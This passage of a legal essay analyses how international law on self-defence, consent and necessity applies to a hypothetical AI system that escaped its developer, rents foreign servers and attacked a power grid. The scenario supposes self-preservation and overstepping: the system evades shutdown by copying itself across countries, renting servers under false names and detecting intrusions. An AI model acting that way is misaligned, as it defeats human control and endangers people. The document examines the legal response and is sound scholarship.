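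The easier way to change the law would be for states to agree on what Article 51 means, either expressly or through practice that shows agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take account of both. States have done something like this for cyber operations. Groups of governmental experts, which included all the permanent members of the Security Council, agreed in reports of 2013, 2015 and 2021 that international law, including the Charter, applies in cyberspace. The General Assembly endorsed the reports, and the Charter did not need to be amended. But the groups needed consensus, so they did little more than affirm that the main rules apply, and states remain divided over private attackers.

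Customary law, by contrast, can change without every state's agreement, and national position papers count as evidence of what states accept. The African Union is an obstacle to such a change because its members make up more than a quarter of the UN. Their view may not be entirely firm, since the African Union's 2005 defence pact defines aggression to include armed force by non-state actors. France has conceded that general practice may shift towards allowing self-defence against such actors. In 2019 a German court, the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia, assumed that this shift had already happened. But all of this concerns people who fight for private groups, and states would have to take a further step to include machines.

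State A could begin that process by reporting its self-defence to the Security Council. Other governments' replies might be easier to interpret than those of 2001, when the Taliban's guilt could explain their support for the victim, because this case has no equivalent of the Taliban. If State B let State A's engineers into the server hall, or even invited an air strike, State A would not need a right of self-defence, and the episode would show little about Article 51. The law would probably develop only if State B refused or did not answer in time.

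Some writers want new rules. In November 2026, the week before states were due to decide in Geneva whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued that existing law governs human decisions and fails to capture the new realities of digital warfare. Such a treaty could do a lot to control the weapons that armies launch, but it would not help State A unless it also covered systems that escape. Draper proposes a universal peace treaty to reduce the risk of war from a militarised superintelligence. That might make states less likely to use a superintelligence against each other, but a system that went to war on its own behalf would not be a party to the treaty.

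Governments may also hesitate to call an AI system an armed attacker because doing so could commit them to the same view of armed groups. Schmitt and Pakkam warn that the legal positions states take on cyber operations could affect the rules for other kinds of force, and the same is true of positions on AI. If Brazil accepted that a program with no state behind it can commit an armed attack, it could hardly keep denying that a militia can. It could try to limit the concession to software that no person directs, but it would then have to explain why such software counts as an armed attacker and Hamas does not.

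## What the attacked state owes the state where the servers stand

Suppose State A persuades other governments that the AI system that caused its blackout was an armed attacker. It must still deal with State B, whose government did not know the system was renting servers there. State A expects another blackout within days and wants the servers shut down before then. What it may lawfully do depends mostly on how State B responds to a request for help. If State B does not cooperate, it also depends on whether the AI system really is an armed attacker.

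### Asking State B

The fastest remedy may be for State A's engineers to write directly to the hosting firm, which can close the system's account as it would close a spammer's. If the firm ignores them, State A can ask State B's government to order the machines shut down.

State B then probably has a legal duty to act. Austria described this duty in an April 2024 paper on cyber operations, reproduced in *National position of Austria (2024)* by CCDCOE, a cyber defence research centre accredited by NATO. A state that knows, or should know, of harmful cyber activity coming from its territory must take the measures that one could reasonably expect of an average state. It does not have to watch its networks all the time, and its control of the territory does not prove that it knew. State B had therefore breached nothing before State A called, but after the call it can no longer claim that it did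 not know. As an example of a breach, Austria describes a government that rejects such a warning about a gang of hackers and refuses to investigate.

State B could also let State A act on its territory. Its consent would make State A's action lawful whether or not the AI is an armed attacker, but only within the limits that State B sets. The International Law Commission gives the example of a state that lets commercial aircraft fly over its land, and whose consent does not extend to military aircraft carrying troops. Similarly, if State B agrees only to admit engineers, its consent does not cover commandos. The hosting firm cannot consent on State B's behalf, so although it can let foreign engineers into its building, it cannot authorise a foreign army to raid it.

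If State B cuts all power to the servers, including the backup generators, State A has no case for using force in State B under either assumption.

### Why a server hall is unlike a guerrilla camp

If the AI is an armed attacker and State B has not cut the power, the American "unwilling or unable" test would allow State A to act in self-defence when State B will not or cannot stop the system. Paddeu, in *Use of Force against Non-State Actors*, notes that states claiming self-defence against private groups rely in practice on the host state's involvement with them. State B was not involved with the AI, so State A has to show instead that State B is now unwilling or unable to help.

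It is fairly easy to imagine a state being unable to shut down a guerrilla camp, because the fighters shoot back, they may hold the surrounding hills, and the army may be too weak to reach them. A commercial data centre has a street address, an electricity supply and staff who will let the police in, and the police do not need to understand AI to turn it off. Almost any government with a working police force can therefore stop the servers once it knows where they are.

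State B could still be unable to act in a few situations. Most simply, its officials might need a court order that takes three days when State A's engineers can see that an attack will start tonight. State A would then have to show that State B had no emergency power to act sooner. The copies might also be hard to find, for example if the system had rented thousands of machines under false names in dozens of buildings. The data centre might stand in a region that a militia has taken from the government. Or the system might have disabled State B's communications, so that nobody could pass on the order to cut the power.

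A harder case is a government that wants to help but could harm its own people by acting at once. The same building might hold the records that State B's hospitals use, and State B might offer to shut it down in four days, after moving the records. It would be unfair to call State B unwilling for protecting its own patients. But 300 people died in the last blackout, and State A can't be expected to wait four days if the next one is due tomorrow. The two governments would have to look for a way to shut down only the system's machines.

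Austria's position would rule out most of these claims. Austria accepts that non-state actors can commit armed attacks through cyberspace, but only if the attack crosses a border. The host state must also be harbouring or substantially supporting the attackers, or be unable to stop them because of "the complete absence of state authority and effective control" over the territory. The data centre in the militia's region would qualify, but a slow court or a failed search for the copies would not. Austria had taken a similar view of lost territory at the 2021 Security Council meeting.

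Austria makes these conditions part of what counts as an armed attack by a non-state actor. This has the strange result that only one of two equally deadly blackouts could count as an armed attack, because it came from a collapsed state and the other from an orderly one. Austria's position does protect orderly states like State B from being bombed over a problem they are trying to fix. Austria does not say clearly whether a government that merely refuses to investigate is harbouring the attacker. Such a government has breached its duty to act, but harbouring suggests something more deliberate.

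### Dropping the word "unable"

Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, raised a related worry. She expects armed groups to acquire AI weapons, such as swarms of drones that pick out crowds, and thinks defending against these weapons will cost more than using them. The poorest countries would then seldom be able to stop such a group, and the unwilling or unable test would repeatedly expose them to foreign force. Her article considers only AI that humans use as a weapon and concentrates on physical attacks, but her proposals also fit the invented case.

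Her main proposal is to drop inability from the test. A victim state could use force only if the territorial state was unwilling either to deal with the threat itself or to accept help. State B could choose what kind of help to accept, as long as it could reasonably be expected to work. This suits a data centre well, because State B could avoid being attacked by letting in State A's engineers.

However, Terranova also lets the victim act alone if it decides, after a joint effort, that the help was not enough, "even if the territorial state does not approve". State A could then bomb State B even though State B had cooperated fully, because the cooperation had failed. That seems to make inability a ground for force again. Her rule would still be an improvement, since State A would have to try working with State B first.

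If states keep the word *unable*, Terranova wants the victim to show in its letter to the Security Council that it can deal with the threat better than the territorial state can. The present test does not require this, although the victim may be as helpless as the territorial state. State A would have to explain what its missile could achieve that State B's electricians could not. This would be a useful constraint, but she would still let the victim decide, even if the comparison favoured the territorial state.

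She would apply both changes to armed groups of every kind, because a separate rule for AI would make an already vague doctrine more confusing. She also recommends investing in defences and controlling exports of AI hardware and software that groups could turn into weapons. Export controls would do little about a system that rents computers already in State B.

Her concern for poor countries applies only partly here. Stopping a drone swarm takes advanced technology, but switching off the servers in a building does not. A poor government might still take longer to trace the system's accounts, and a system trying to avoid shutdown would have a reason to rent servers where the authorities were slowest.

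### A remote shutdown or a missile

If State B will not or cannot act, State A could hack into the server hall and delete the system, or it could destroy the building, and the law treats these differently. In Austria's view, a state's cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty if it does physical damage there, and may violate it even if it only interrupts critical infrastructure temporarily. The operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. A careful deletion that left the machines intact would probably be a breach of sovereignty at most, while a missile strike on the building would clearly be a use of force against State B.

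Force in self-defence must be necessary, so State A could use the missile only if nothing less, such as hacking, would work. Hacking would do less harm to the hosting firm's other customers. It could also preserve the system's logs, which matter because State A has to prove its case and a missile might destroy its best evidence.

But a remote shutdown may fail. The company in State C built this system to find flaws in software, so the system might detect the intrusion and copy itself to another country within minutes. A missile strike would leave it no time to do that, though it would not affect copies already elsewhere. State A could reasonably skip the remote shutdown if its engineers had good evidence that attempting it would only make the system spread.

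State A must also limit the harm to other people who use the servers. A large data centre may have thousands of customers, including clinics and banks, some of them in countries unconnected with the dispute. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in a war. State B may have put its hospitals at risk by letting them use the same data centre as anonymous tenants. To reduce the harm, State A could find out who else uses the building, strike when few staff are there, or aim at the power supply instead of the server hall. Warning the customers would be difficult, because the system is also a customer and would receive the warning.

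State A might owe compensation even if its operation was lawful. The International Law Commission left open whether a state must compensate for material loss when a circumstance precludes the wrongfulness of its act. It reasoned that a state could otherwise shift the burden of protecting itself onto an innocent third state. The Commission did not specify when compensation is due and left this for the states concerned to agree.

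The legal basis for the strike may therefore affect whether State B can claim compensation. State A could argue that it owes nothing if Article 51 by itself permits the strike in State B, because it then needs no excuse. But if Tsagourias is right that Article 21 excuses the incidental harm to State B's sovereignty, State B can at least ask for compensation for its losses. State B might therefore prefer his theory, although it also allows the strike.

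### If the AI is not an armed attacker

Without an armed attacker, State A cannot rely on Article 51. It could lawfully bomb the data centre only with State B's consent or the Security Council's authorisation. Kajtár (2021), in *On Necessity as a Legal Basis in Counter-Terrorism Operations*, notes that the Council has authorised measures against non-state actors many times since 1990. It might do so again, but a permanent member could veto the resolution, and State A has only days to act.

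Countermeasures are one alternative, but they must stop short of force, and the International Law Commission allows them only against a state that has broken international law. If State B refused to look into State A's warning, State A could probably hack into the server hall to stop the system and press State B to do its duty. Austria accepts that a state might not have to give notice first in an urgent case. But if State B is doing its best and failing, it has not broken international law, so State A cannot take countermeasures against it.

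The attacked state could still plead necessity, though the International Court of Justice considered that plea in its Wall opinion and rejected it as an excuse for Israel's barrier. According to CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a state can invoke it to act against non-state actors. The plea requires neither an attacker nor any wrongdoing by the state where the servers stand, so the attacked state could avoid arguing over whether the AI counts as an attacker.

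The conditions are strict, however:

- State A must face a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest. Another winter blackout would qualify, but State A is not the only judge of the danger and needs evidence.
- Its action must be the only way to remove the peril. State A loses the plea if State B would cut the power in time, even if cooperating with State B would be slower or more expensive.
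- The action must not seriously impair an essential interest of State B. Deleting one program would not, but shutting down State B's hospitals would.
- State A must not have contributed substantially to the danger, for example by commissioning the system.

A remote shutdown could meet these conditions. Article 26 is a further obstacle to excusing a missile strike, because it allows no excuse for breaching a peremptory norm such as the ban on aggression. The 1974 Definition of Aggression lists the bombardment of another state's territory as an example, so a missile strike on a data centre comes close to aggression.

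Some scholars think necessity could still excuse force too limited to count as aggression. Kajtár traces their argument to an ambiguous 1980 report by the Commission, but replies that the same report repeatedly treats any forcible violation of another state's territory as a breach of a peremptory norm. Austria also regards the whole ban on force as peremptory.

Kajtár has two further arguments that would hold even if the ban on smaller uses of force were not peremptory. The first is that the Charter already provides for emergencies through self-defence and the Security Council, which implies that it leaves no room for another exception. The second is that the rules on force exist to decide when force is lawful, so the rules on excuses should not decide it. The Commission's commentary supports the second argument, explaining that necessity is not meant to cover conduct that the rules on force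 already regulate. Kajtár also finds little support in state practice. He identifies only two occasions since 1945 when a state relied on necessity to justify force, both involving Belgium, over the Congo in 1960 and Kosovo in 1999.

By contrast, Vidmar (2017), in *The Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity*, denies that states have a right of self-defence against private groups abroad. He argues that the word *unable* makes a government responsible for an attack that it did all it could to prevent. He would keep force in such a country illegal but sometimes excuse it afterwards, much as a driver might not be prosecuted for speeding to a hospital. He cites the *Caroline* raid, which the Commission also regards as a case of necessity.

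This approach has some appeal in the case of a rogue AI, because nobody would have to call State B an accomplice or the program an attacker. But Vidmar does not explain how the plea could succeed despite Article 26. The *Caroline* raid is little help as a precedent, because it predates the Charter's ban on force. The *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked tanker that Britain bombed in 1967 to burn off its oil, is no better, because the wreck lay outside any state's territory.

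Kajtár therefore has the stronger case. If the AI is not an armed attacker, State A could probably hack the servers in State B as a last resort, but it could not bomb them. He believes states seldom need the plea, because a territorial state is often linked closely enough to an attack for the victim to rely on self-defence. However, a government that has never heard of the system has no such link.

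### Copies in five states

Suppose the system keeps copies in five countries whose governments react differently. The table applies the American and Austrian positions, assuming the AI counts as an armed attacker. Mexico, Brazil and China would reject the use of force in any of the five without that country's consent.

| State | What its government does | If the AI is an armed attacker | If it is not |
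| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | Cuts the power the same day | State A has no need for force | The same |
| D | Admits State A's engineers but no soldiers | The engineers may do what State D has agreed to | The same |
| E | Refuses to investigate | The American test permits force if nothing less would work; Austria's position is unclear | State A may try a remote shutdown, probably as a countermeasure |
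| F | Has lost the region to a militia | Both positions permit force if nothing less would work | State A may try a remote shutdown, if it can plead necessity |
| G | Is searching but cannot find the copies | The American test may permit force, if State A can find them; Austria's does not | State A may try a remote shutdown, if it can plead necessity |

State E's refusal does not entitle State A to bomb anything in State G. Each government has its own rights over its territory, so State A needs a justification specific to each government. It would have to make five requests, judge five answers and defend each operation separately.

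The five operations still depend on each other in practice. Force in State E might end the attack if the other four governments have dealt with their copies. Otherwise, bombing State E alone may achieve nothing, because the remaining copies can keep probing State A's grid. State A would struggle to show that such a strike was necessary unless it had a workable plan for the other countries too.

The copies can also move faster than an armed group, which usually needs time to set up a new base across a border. The system can leave State B while officials there are still reading State A's request, and State A must then start again with a sixth government.

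### Consent given in advance

States could save time by agreeing beforehand what each may do on another's territory. A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes such an agreement. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, and its *Article XII* would let the parties use force to do so. It invokes Article 51 of the Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions".

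The draft treats whoever develops or deploys superintelligence as the threat. A party could act on credible evidence that a "State or other actor" was doing this or about to, even if that actor had never joined the treaty. The drafters presumably had governments and companies in mind. "Other actor" might also cover an AI system using rented servers to build a more capable successor. But the system in the invented case is attacking a power grid, so Article XII would not help State A against it.

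The draft treaty would let one party sabotage another's AI development by hacking, seize its clusters of chips, or send armed forces to destroy its AI hardware. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The acting party would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the operation to take territory or change a regime. The other parties would promise not to retaliate and not to treat a compliant action as aggression. The treaty's Executive Council would review each action.

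It is not certain that a state can validly agree to this. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, so states could not license one another to commit aggression. But consent can affect whether such a norm has been breached, and the International Law Commission accepts that a state may allow foreign forces on its territory for a lawful purpose. The African Union's founding treaty is also a partial precedent, since it lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. However, the Union's assembly makes that decision, whereas *Article XII* would let a single party judge the evidence and attack.

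A party accused of breaking the treaty might also deny it. If the evidence against it was wrong, the strike might fall outside what it had agreed to and might even be an armed attack. Kajtár holds that no international obligation can exclude the right of self-defence. The promise not to retaliate would then be least reliable when the parties disagreed about the facts, and those are the most dangerous cases.

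A treaty could address State A's problem without requiring any government to accept being bombed. Each party might agree to shut down, within, say, six hours of a warning, any servers on its territory that were attacking another party. If the host state missed the deadline, the victim could disable the servers remotely. State A would then not have to prove that the AI was an armed attacker.

Under the general law of treaties, neither treaty could bind a state that had not joined it unless that state consented. The parties to the draft could promise not to punish one another for bombing an outside state's data centre, but they could not consent to the bombing on that state's behalf.

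They would therefore need a right to use force that existed without the treaty. Article 51 does not supply one, because it requires an armed attack, and training an AI model is not an attack on anyone. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but *Article XII* requires only that the development work be imminent. Supporters could reply that superintelligence would threaten everyone and that defence would come too late once it existed. In a case about necessity, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain. But an outsider building such a system would presumably dispute that the peril was certain, and necessity probably could not excuse bombing it anyway.

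The Security Council could bind states that are not parties, because it can authorise force against any state under Chapter VII. The draft lists an appeal to the Council, sanctions and visa bans among the steps that parties should normally try first, but it would let them attack without the Council's approval.
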